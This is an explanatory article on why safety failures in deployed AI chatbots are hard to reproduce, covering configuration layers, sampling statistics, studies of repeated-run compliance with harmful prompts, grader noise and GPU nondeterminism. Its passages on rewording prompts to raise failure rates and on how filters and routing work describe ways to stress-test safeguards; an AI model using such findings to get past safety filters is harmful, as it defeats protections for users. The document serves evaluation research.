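# Why safety failures in deployed AI products are hard to reproduce and debug

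## The parts of an AI product that decide whether it refuses

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that run these chatbots publish rules about what they should not help with, such as building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A product's safety behaviour is how it responds to a request that its rules restrict. It may refuse, answer in part, answer in full, redirect the user (to a crisis line, for instance) or block the exchange. A guardrail failure occurs when the product gives an answer that its rules forbid or blocks one that they allow.

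When someone reports a safety failure, the obvious first step is to enter the same prompt again. Often the product now refuses, and the investigator cannot tell whether somebody has fixed the fault or the first answer was a rare accident. The second attempt may also have run on a different version of the product. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts the breakdowns of applications that use language models into fifteen types and argues that they are failures of whole systems, not of models. This argument is based on earlier literature rather than measurements, but the companies' own help pages partly support it. They show that the model is only one of about eleven parts that shape an answer, and that the provider can change nearly all of them without any action by the user.

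### The path of one message

When someone types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, most large services process it in roughly the following steps, though the order varies between products and some steps run more than once.

Users have more control over the app than over the other parts. The company publishes new builds, the phone installs them, and a settings screen usually shows the build number. Some features need a recent build. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the availability of audio uploads depends on region, workspace settings, model and "client version".

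Each message arrives with the identity of an account, and the provider's servers look up what they hold about that account. The subscription plan can determine which model answers. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, it gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers a model called GPT-6 Sol and gave people on the Free and Go plans a different one called GPT-6 Luna. Two users could both believe they were using "GPT-6" while using different models. Region can also determine which features are available. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users can at least look up their own plan and country.

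Age is less simple because the provider may estimate it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company uses signals such as the topics an account holder discusses and the times of day they use the product, and a new estimate can move an adult's account into the version for teenagers. That version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), has stronger safeguards around self-harm, violence and sexual content. The user gets an email about the move and can find the age category in the settings, so this is one of the more visible changes on the whole path. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the EU would get the system some weeks after other places.

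An account's recent history can also affect whether the product refuses a request. OpenAI said in June 2026 that an account that made many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity could be placed under extra checks temporarily. These checks would run on every request to certain models, whatever its subject, and activity in Codex, the company's coding agent, could affect ChatGPT. An investigator who repeats a user's prompt from a new account lacks that history, so they may not get the same result.

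Whether a product refuses can also depend on the experiments a user is assigned to. In an A/B test, the company gives different groups of users different versions of the product and compares the results. The version a user gets is that user's experiment arm. In a staged rollout, the company releases a change to a growing share of users, so different people have different versions for hours or weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both, including one rollout that took two days to reach everybody. Only the company controls these assignments, and users usually cannot see them. Published notes don't fully settle which version a user has. For *ChatGPT*, an item on the technology site Notebookcheck, Zahn (2026) checked a free account in Germany and found a menu that OpenAI's notes had listed only for paid plans.

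The router then decides which model answers each message, based partly on usage limits and safety. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a smaller model began to take over for subscribers who had used up their allowance of a larger one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional messages might go to a different model, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who did not ask got no notice of the switch.

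The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or a developer puts before the user's words in the model's input. The provider can rewrite it at any time, and the user usually sees neither the text nor the change. Anthropic is more open than most providers, but its *System prompts* gives only one version for each current model, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish, so a user who turns on web search may also get different instructions.

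After the system prompt, the model reads the earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the product remembers about the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can edit or delete much of this, but they cannot see everything that shaped an answer, because the list of sources that sometimes appears under it may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations. Turning memory off does not turn off safety uses like this one. The context state is everything the model reads besides the latest message.

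A filter is a separate program or model on the provider's servers that checks the input or output and can block or alter it. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the company's most capable generally available models. Filters check every request to these models and everything else the models read, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a block that the user's own words would not. In the apps, a flagged biology question normally goes to a weaker model, Opus 5, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. (Anthropic at first hid one of its safeguards from users and then reversed the policy, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.) Users can't see which version of the filter flagged their request. On 6 August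 2026 Anthropic updated the biology filter in its own products, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to get the update later, so for a while requests to the same model name could pass through different filters.

Now the model itself runs. It turns the context state and the message into a list of scores, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and a provider can put new weights behind an old product name. A sampler then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model runs again. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the sampler picks it with probability

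*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and that the refusal scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1 the product starts to refuse 88% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and at 0 the sampler always takes the likelier token, though even this does not guarantee the same text twice, because the arithmetic on the servers can vary. The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed; with the same seed, the same draws come out. In a consumer app the provider normally sets both, out of the user's sight.

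The answer still has to pass the provider's output filter, which may stop it halfway. The app then displays it in the way the company has chosen, and the user sees the result but not the steps before it. GPT-6 in ChatGPT, for example, can begin to answer while it is still working and add more later. A screenshot therefore records only one moment, and the finished answer may have been longer, or a filter may have cut it off.

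The versions and settings in force for one request, from the app build to the output filter, form its configuration.

### The app and the API

Developers can reach many of the same models through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send text to a model and receive the reply. The developer names the model, writes the system prompt, supplies any earlier turns and, on many models, sets the temperature. This makes the API far easier to test than the app, but also a different product. Anthropic's changes to its apps' system prompts do not apply to the API. The filters can differ too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's API safeguards are not the ones it uses in Codex. The Claude apps pass a blocked request to another model by default, but the API does so only if the developer has set it up.

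The API gives more information in one respect. It returns the same general code, "refusal", whether a Claude model declines a request itself or a filter blocks it, but Anthropic adds a field that names the filter if one was responsible. Anyone debugging a wrongful refusal can use that field to tell whether the model or a filter caused it.

API users also choose whether to request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed name, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, its *Changelog* recorded that the alias "gpt-5.6" pointed to the model "gpt-5.6-sol". Users can't reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot.

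A harmful answer obtained through the API shows what the model can produce with the API's filters in place, but not whether the app would have given the same answer.

### What "reproduce" can mean

People who disagree about whether a failure is reproducible sometimes mean different things by "reproducible". They may mean that a new run gives the same text, word for word. They may mean that it gives the same safety decision, so the wording can differ as long as a grader (a person, rule or model that labels responses as refusal, partial answer or compliance) gives both answers the same label. Or they may mean that the product's failure rate over many runs is the same as before, within sampling error.

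Suppose a product answers a certain forbidden question 3 times in 100. An engineer who asks it once will probably get a refusal, and so will reproduce neither the original text nor the decision to answer. But the product may not have changed, and its failure rate may still be exactly 3%.

To debug a safety failure, an engineer mostly needs to reproduce the same safety decision on a configuration that she can change one part at a time. If the bad answer keeps recurring with the old filter and stops with the new one, and she has changed nothing else, the old filter is the likely cause, even if the answer's wording varies. If the failure is rare, she has to compare failure rates instead, which takes many more runs. Identical text is useful mainly as a sign that she has accurately rebuilt the original conditions.

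An auditor needs the failure rate to judge how the product treats everyone who uses it. A single failure, however well documented, shows only that the rate was above zero. The rate also has to come with the configuration and prompts that produced it, or nobody can check it later.

A court trying to establish what a product told one person on a particular day needs a record of the exact text. Running the prompt again gives weak evidence either way. If the product fails to refuse that prompt 3% of the time, a refusal on the rerun does almost nothing to discredit the person who complained, and a failure proves only that such an answer was possible. The failure rate becomes relevant if the case depends on whether the company should have known of the danger.

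### A screenshot from Dublin

In a hypothetical case, a user in Dublin writes to a chatbot company to report that last Tuesday the chatbot gave harmful instructions it should have refused to give, and attaches a screenshot. The screenshot shows the question and the answer but not the configuration, so the company's engineers might start by counting the possible configurations.

| What the screenshot leaves open | Versions in play |
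|---|---|
| App: web, iPhone or Android | 3 |
| Age category: adult or teenager | 2 |
| Plan, and with it the default model | 2 |
| Two experiments with two arms each | 4 |
| Router: default model or the one for sensitive messages | 2 |
| System prompt: web search on or off | 2 |
| Memory: off, older system or newer system | 3 |
| Filter: before or after an update that day | 2 |

These multiply to 1,152 configurations. The numbers are made up, but most of the rows correspond to something OpenAI or Anthropic does. The total is somewhat too high because some combinations will hardly occur (few teenagers are on a business plan). Most of the differences probably don't affect this refusal, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do. Running each configuration a hundred times, enough for only a rough failure rate, would take 115,200 runs.

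Even that count leaves out the context state, which nobody can count in the same way. The screenshot may not show earlier turns, custom instructions, an attached file, or a safety summary from a conversation weeks before. The user may also have regenerated the answer five times and captured only the sixth version. A shared link to the conversation restores the visible turns, but in ChatGPT it omits the memory sources.

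The user can easily fill some of the gaps by saying which app they used and whether web search and memory were on. They can also look up their plan and age category, though the settings show today's category, which may not be the one that applied last Tuesday. Those answers divide the number of possible configurations by 72, leaving 16. The 16 differ in their experiment arms, the router's choice and the filter version, and the user can't find out any of these.

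The company might be able to tell which of the 16 combinations handled a request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* lists what people should send to support if the company keeps blocking their legitimate requests: the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID if they have one. An engineer could use the request ID to find the right combination, provided that the company's logs recorded the experiment arms, the route and the filter version, and still exist. Without an ID, the engineer has to search by time, and a mistake about the time zone can lead to the wrong record. For example, 12:30 a.m. on a summer Tuesday in Dublin is still Monday on a server that uses Coordinated Universal Time. If the filter was updated that day, a one-hour error can lead the engineer to the wrong version.

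## How often the same prompt fails again

Suppose the log for the Dublin screenshot still exists and identifies one of the 16 configurations, and the engineer can run the user's prompt on that configuration as often as she likes. She runs it once and the chatbot refuses. Whether she should doubt the screenshot or try again depends on how often this configuration fails on this prompt, and she can't learn that from a single try.

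### From scores to a chance of refusing

The earlier formula for turning scores into probabilities, called the softmax, becomes simpler when only a refusing and a compliant token are in the running. If *d* is the refusing token's score minus the other's, the product starts to refuse with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

At a given temperature, how often the product starts to refuse depends only on the gap between its scores for refusing and complying. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.1 in favor of refusing makes it start to refuse 52% of the time, so two people who send the same prompt have about an even chance of getting opposite answers. With a gap of 4.6, it complies about 1% of the time, which is rare enough for most testers to miss.

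Lowering the temperature makes the more likely response, whether refusal or compliance, even more likely. If the logit for refusal is 4.6 higher than the logit for compliance, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.7 cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.14%. If compliance has the higher logit, the same change makes failures more common. Even at a temperature of 0, small variations in the servers' arithmetic can change the response when the two logits are nearly equal.

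The first few tokens matter so much because the model reads its own words as it goes on. An answer that begins "I can't" usually ends as a refusal. But a model can change course in the middle of an answer, and models that reason before they reply may settle the question in text that the user never sees. The full failure probability *p* therefore adds up the chances of every answer that would count as a failure:

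*p* = Σ<sub>*y* in *F*</sub> Π<sub>*t*</sub> P(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *x* is everything the model reads, *F* is the set of failing answers and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the answer *y*. There are far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum directly. In practice, people run the prompt many times and count.

### How many tries it takes

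If each try fails with probability *p* and the tries are independent, one try passes with probability 1 − *p* and all of *n* tries pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a prompt fails 1% of the time, an engineer who runs it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, she needs 299 tries (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). She also has to test at the temperature the app uses. If the app runs at 1 and she tests at 0.7, the two-token example above implies that she needs more than 2,100 tries.

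The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after *n* tries with no failures. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 refusals in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 refusals in a row.

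Showing that a fix worked is harder, because the engineer has to compare two rates and each of them comes with sampling noise. The usual approximation for the number of tries on each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that is. If the fix cut the rate from 2% to 1%, she needs about 2,300 tries on the old version and 2,300 on the new one. She would expect about 46 failures on the first and 23 on the second.

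| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 20 tries | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tries per version to show that a fix halved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 | about 200 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 4% | 1,497 | about 23,500 |

A company can easily run a prompt thousands of times on its own servers, but outsiders who test a consumer app by hand usually repeat a prompt only a few times. They can find faults like the one in the first row but are unlikely to find the others.

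### When only some accounts have the fault

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of failing, which experiments and staged rollouts can make false. Suppose a fault appears in 20% of tries, but only for the 5% of accounts in one experiment arm. The failure rate averaged over all accounts is 1%, so an engineer who forgot about the arms would expect a 63% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 100 tries.

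If she makes all her tries from one test account, she will probably not see the fault. There is a 95% chance that the account is in the wrong arm, where no number of tries will help. If it is in the right arm, 20 tries have a 99% chance of showing the fault. Overall, 20 tries from one account find it 0.05 × (1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>) of the time, or about 4.9%, and more tries could not raise that above 5%.

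If she makes one try from each of twenty accounts, each try has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. This more than triples her chance of reproducing the failure for the same amount of work. The chance is still low, partly because there is a 36% probability that none of the twenty accounts is in the affected arm.

The account most likely to reproduce the fault is the one that reported it. If the user in Dublin is still in the same experiment arm, 20 tries from that account have a 99% chance of showing the fault at least once. The user may say that it happens constantly while the company's testers say that it never does, and both be right about their own accounts. Twenty tries without the fault from a fresh account are therefore almost no evidence against the complaint.

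### Twenty answers to each of 876 prompts

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often models change their decision when given the same harmful prompt again. The experiment ran 876 prompts from a public collection called BeaverTails through four small open models with 7 to 12 billion weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each prompt ran at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds at each, which gave 20 answers per prompt and model and 70,080 in all. There was no system prompt and Larsen describes no filter, so the experiment isolates the model and the sampler from most of the other parts of a product. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

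Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label over their 20 runs. This is called a flip, and it doesn't have to be a change from refusal to compliance. The average across the four models was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. So perhaps one prompt in nine sometimes drew a full answer and sometimes did not.

Part of the flipping came from mixing temperatures. When the temperature was fixed and only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1, depending on the model. But these figures also come from five runs per prompt instead of twenty, and flips are more likely to show up with more runs. If a prompt gets a full answer 3% of the time, at least one full answer will appear in 14% of sets of five runs and 46% of sets of twenty. A flip rate is therefore hard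 to interpret without the number of runs, and rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

Larsen's stability index avoids some of this trouble. For each prompt, it is the share of the 20 answers that received the most common label:

SSI = max(*n*<sub>refuse</sub>, *n*<sub>partial</sub>, *n*<sub>comply</sub>) / 20.

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its index was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable.

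The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that always complied would score a perfect 1. Gemma was the most consistent of the four models and refused least often (79% of the time), while Qwen 3 refused most often (92.5%) and had the highest flip rate. A prompt with 16 refusals and 4 full answers has an index of exactly 0.8, so it counts as stable, even though someone who sends it five times will probably get at least one full answer.

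The instability also varied widely by subject. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models seem to be least consistent where the rule is unclear, as with copyright, where quoting a short passage is often fine. The average over the whole collection therefore predicts little about a particular complaint, especially one about a subject like self-harm.

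Larsen also asked how far one run can be trusted. A single answer matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.4% of cases. At a fixed temperature the agreement with the majority of five seeds was better, from 97.7% at 0 down to 94.2% at 1. With three runs, the match with the 20-run majority rose to 95%, and Larsen recommended at least three samples per prompt, or ten or more for decisions about deployment. (Some of the figures differ between versions of the paper. These are from the version of December 2025.)

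Three samples are enough to learn what a model usually does, but they often miss the occasional failures that a safety investigator mostly wants to find. For the product in the previous section, which fails 3% of the time, the majority label from three runs will correctly be "refusal" 99.7% of the time, but the runs will include a failure only 9% of the time. Even if the failure rate is 20%, three runs will miss it about half the time. More runs don't help if the analyst keeps only the majority label, because a prompt that draws 11 refusals and 9 full answers is still recorded as a refusal.

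In Larsen's data, checking for any fully compliant answer gives a better warning than the majority label. At least one of the 20 answers was fully compliant in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Among those 454, the median number of tries needed to get a compliant answer was just 2. The other 3,050 combinations gave no compliant answer in 20 runs, but by the formula above, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

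### What ten thousand runs bring out

A later experiment shows what such clean records can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each of 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small models 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. They asked the questions plainly, without tricks to get round the safety training. They also ran each question once with the sampler always choosing the most likely token, as many safety tests do.

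| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in the single run | Questions with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which Larsen also tested, looks very safe in the first column and unsafe in the second. The models' ranking can also change with the number of runs. Up to about a thousand runs, Qwen 2.5 7B had given harmful answers to more of the questions than Llama 3.1 8B, but after that, Llama had done so for more.

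The figures in the second column, including the 74%, are approximate because grading errors accumulate over repeated runs in the same way as failures. If a grader wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never fails will still appear to have failed on 63% of the questions after 10,000 runs of each. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can be wrong. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader's error rate on ordinary refusals was well below one in 10,000, so most of the differences between models are probably real.

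Engineers repeating a prompt also need to use its exact words, because rewording it can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective, then estimated the failure rates again. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen's estimated rate rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording. An engineer who retypes a question from memory, or works from a user's summary, may be testing a prompt with a quite different failure rate.

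A failure that is rare per request can still happen often in a service with many users. If a configuration fails with probability *p* and receives *Q* requests, the expected number of failures is *Q* × *p*. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would give one harmful answer a day on average, though by the earlier formula about 37% of days would have none. The company would keep receiving valid complaints about a failure that its engineers could hardly ever reproduce.

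*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) builds a test method on this idea. The method takes its name from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to reveal weaknesses early. It runs each prompt many times, sometimes at a raised temperature, treats every answer as an independent trial, and multiplies the resulting failure rate by the expected traffic. The main experiment gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

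Broadwater then worked out the expected failures per 100,000 requests for two of the models at temperature 0, using three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but the factor ranges from 2.5 to more than 11. The middle definition counts any response to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refuses, even if the response is safe and suggests an alternative. A company whose rules allow partial answers or redirection would have to count differently, which would change its incident total a great deal without any change in the product.

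These totals also assume that all 100,000 requests resemble the test prompts, which Broadwater chose because they were risky. Real traffic is mostly harmless. If one request in a thousand were like the test prompts, 100,000 requests would include 100 of them, and Gemma would give about five harmful answers. A company can use this calculation if it knows how many risky requests it receives, but outsiders usually don't have that number.

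Broadwater's argument that short tests hide risk is weaker than it looks. With three runs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on a benchmark-style scale and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, so the two seemed almost equal. But under Broadwater's scoring rule, the labels from the 100-run test imply a score of only about 0.88 for Gemma. An average over three runs is noisier than one over a hundred, but not systematically higher, so the difference must come mostly from something else, perhaps from how the two tests graded answers. Extra runs do help identify prompts that fail occasionally, and for every model fewer prompts had a perfect record after the longer test.

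The measured effects of temperature only partly match what the softmax implies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that in a trial of one Gemma model, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In the main experiment, however, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Engineers therefore can't assume that lowering the temperature will reduce every kind of failure. The GPT-OSS result is weak evidence that a higher temperature makes a model refuse more reliably, because most of its failures at 0 were incoherent text.

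Broadwater also observed that estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That may be true of an average over 90 prompts, but 50 runs of one prompt without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. The formulas treat each answer as independent, but as Broadwater notes, server conditions can affect many answers at once, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the formulas give. The experiment arm in the earlier example is an extreme case, because all tries from one account fall in the same arm.

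Repeated runs are fairly cheap for a tester with access to the model. Broadwater estimates that 50 runs of each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, including grading. At that price, the 4,600 runs needed to show that a fix cut a failure rate from 2% to 1% would cost about $0.40. Larger models and longer conversations cost far more, but even a thousand times that amount would be small compared with the cost of a few weeks of an engineer's time.

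### The grader varies too

With thousands of runs, another language model nearly always labels the answers. Its labeling adds a second source of variation, which is easy to mistake for variation in the answers themselves.

The measured failure rate depends on the grader. Larsen had two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,040 answers, and they agreed on 89%. But Llama labeled 1,955 answers as full compliance and Claude labeled 2,915, so the measured failure rate was about 50% higher with Claude as the grader. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the two agreed, the share of prompts that flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the removed answers were probably real borderline cases, so grader disagreement accounts for at most about a third of the flipping.

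A single grader can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the free evaluation software that Japan's AI Safety Institute released in September 2025 (AISI Japan, 2026). Tamba found that aisev called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1 and the verdicts became partly random. When Tamba repeated the same grading 20 times, the verdicts on the most borderline items split about evenly between pass and fail.

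Setting the temperature to 0 helped but did not solve the problem. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even when the settings forced the grader to choose the most likely token. The sample was very small and included only borderline items, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary verdicts change. Studies of graders used for other purposes give a better idea. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two small OpenAI models as graders at temperatures of 1 and 0. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

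This noise matters less for averages than for single cases. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread in a grader's scores for the same answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the average scores ranked the answers equally well. Ayyagari (2026) found something similar in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which tested graders that judge answer quality. Even at temperature 0 with a fixed model version, they changed between 0.13% and about 10% of their verdicts, depending on the grader. With the main grader, the models in the top places stayed the same in all ten repetitions, although some in the middle swapped places.

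Someone investigating a single incident can't rely on this averaging. If the grader labels the complaint's answer a failure today and a partial answer tomorrow, the engineer may think she has fixed something. When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a product fails 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers. The measured failure rate will be 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged answers will be acceptable. Showing that a fix cut the true rate from 2% to 1% then takes about 4,500 tries per version, compared with 2,300 with a perfect grader.

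An engineer can fairly easily separate variation in the model's answers from variation in the grader if she saves every answer. She can give the same saved answer to the grader several times, and any change in the verdict must come from the grader. If she generates a new answer each time, she can't tell whether a different verdict came from the answer or the grader. People can read the few answers on which the grader's verdict keeps changing.

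Testers can't always turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of 0. With such models, the main way left to measure the noise is to repeat the runs, whether the model is giving answers or grading them. For graders that rank models, Ayyagari recommends at least five repetitions and publishing the flip rate.

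## How batching, arithmetic and compression change refusals

Even at a temperature of 0, a shared server often gives different texts for the same prompt. The blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 had one token and 8 had another.

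### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Bfloat16, a common format for running models, keeps only two or three decimal digits. Each addition can introduce a rounding error, so the order of additions can change the total.

Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three digits, and the score of the token that opens a refusal is the sum of 100 and four 0.4s. The exact sum is 101.6. If the computer starts from 100 and adds the 0.4s one at a time, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 at each step, so the score is 100. If it adds the 0.4s together first, it gets 1.6, and 100 + 1.6 rounds to 102. At temperature 0, the sampler picks the token with the highest score. If the token that opens a compliant answer scores 101, the sampler picks that token after the first calculation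 and the refusal token after the second. The model then generates the rest of the answer as a continuation of that token.

The order of addition depends on how the chip divides the work. Large models mostly run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate at the same time, and a server usually processes several users' requests together, which is called batching. When the batch is large, each core can add a whole sum from start to finish, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum between two cores and combine their results. In the example, a single core gets 100. If one core takes the 100 and another adds the four 0.4s, the combined result is 102. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control.

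Real rounding errors are much smaller than this relative to the scores, although many occur in a model's computation. At temperature 0, they change the answer only when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

Changing the batch can change the numbers a GPU computes for the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab shows that the first row of a matrix gives different numbers when the GPU processes it alone and when it processes it with 2,047 other rows. When the GPU multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same bits each time. People used to attribute the variation to GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, with the chip adding up their results as they arrive. The post argues that this plays no part when a language model generates text. Some GPU programs do add results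 in order of arrival, but the calculation that turns a prompt into scores doesn't need those programs.

On He's account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers, and the answers seem random because other users' requests vary. An engineer could therefore, in principle, recreate the batch or make the arithmetic independent of it. If the order of arrival were the cause instead, she could never be sure of recreating a calculation.

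Later results fit He's account. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran 100 prompts twice through each of two small models on a single Apple computer, and every answer was identical between runs. Larsen's seed experiment used a server program with a batch size of 32. In a later comparison of texts produced at temperature 0, Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The two studies used different models and chips, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

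Traffic can also change the arithmetic through the server's cache. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server keeps intermediate results for text it has recently processed, and that the amount it can reuse affects how it groups the sums for a new request. The grouping also depends on whether the model read the text or wrote it, because servers read text in bulk but write it one token at a time. If an engineer replays a recorded conversation by pasting it into a new request, the model reads the earlier answers that it originally wrote, so the rounding may differ even if nobody else is using the server.

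### How close the tie has to be

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much batching changes the probabilities of individual tokens. They ran questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times each in batches of 2 to 16, using four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four types of chip. The probability hardly changed for about 90% of the candidate tokens, and it varied by five percentage points or more for only about 1%. Almost all the large changes were in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

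The softmax explains this pattern. The underlying scores varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, but when only a refusing and a compliant token are in the running at a temperature of 1, a small change Δ*d* in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of refusing by about

Δ*p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) Δ*d*.

If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a 50% chance of refusing becomes 52.5%, while a 99% chance becomes 99.1%.

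For a product that runs at a temperature of 1, a small shift in the token probabilities matters much less than the sampler's random draws. It mainly interferes with exact replay, since the same seed can then lead to a different token. At temperature 0, the same shift can turn a refusal into a compliant answer.

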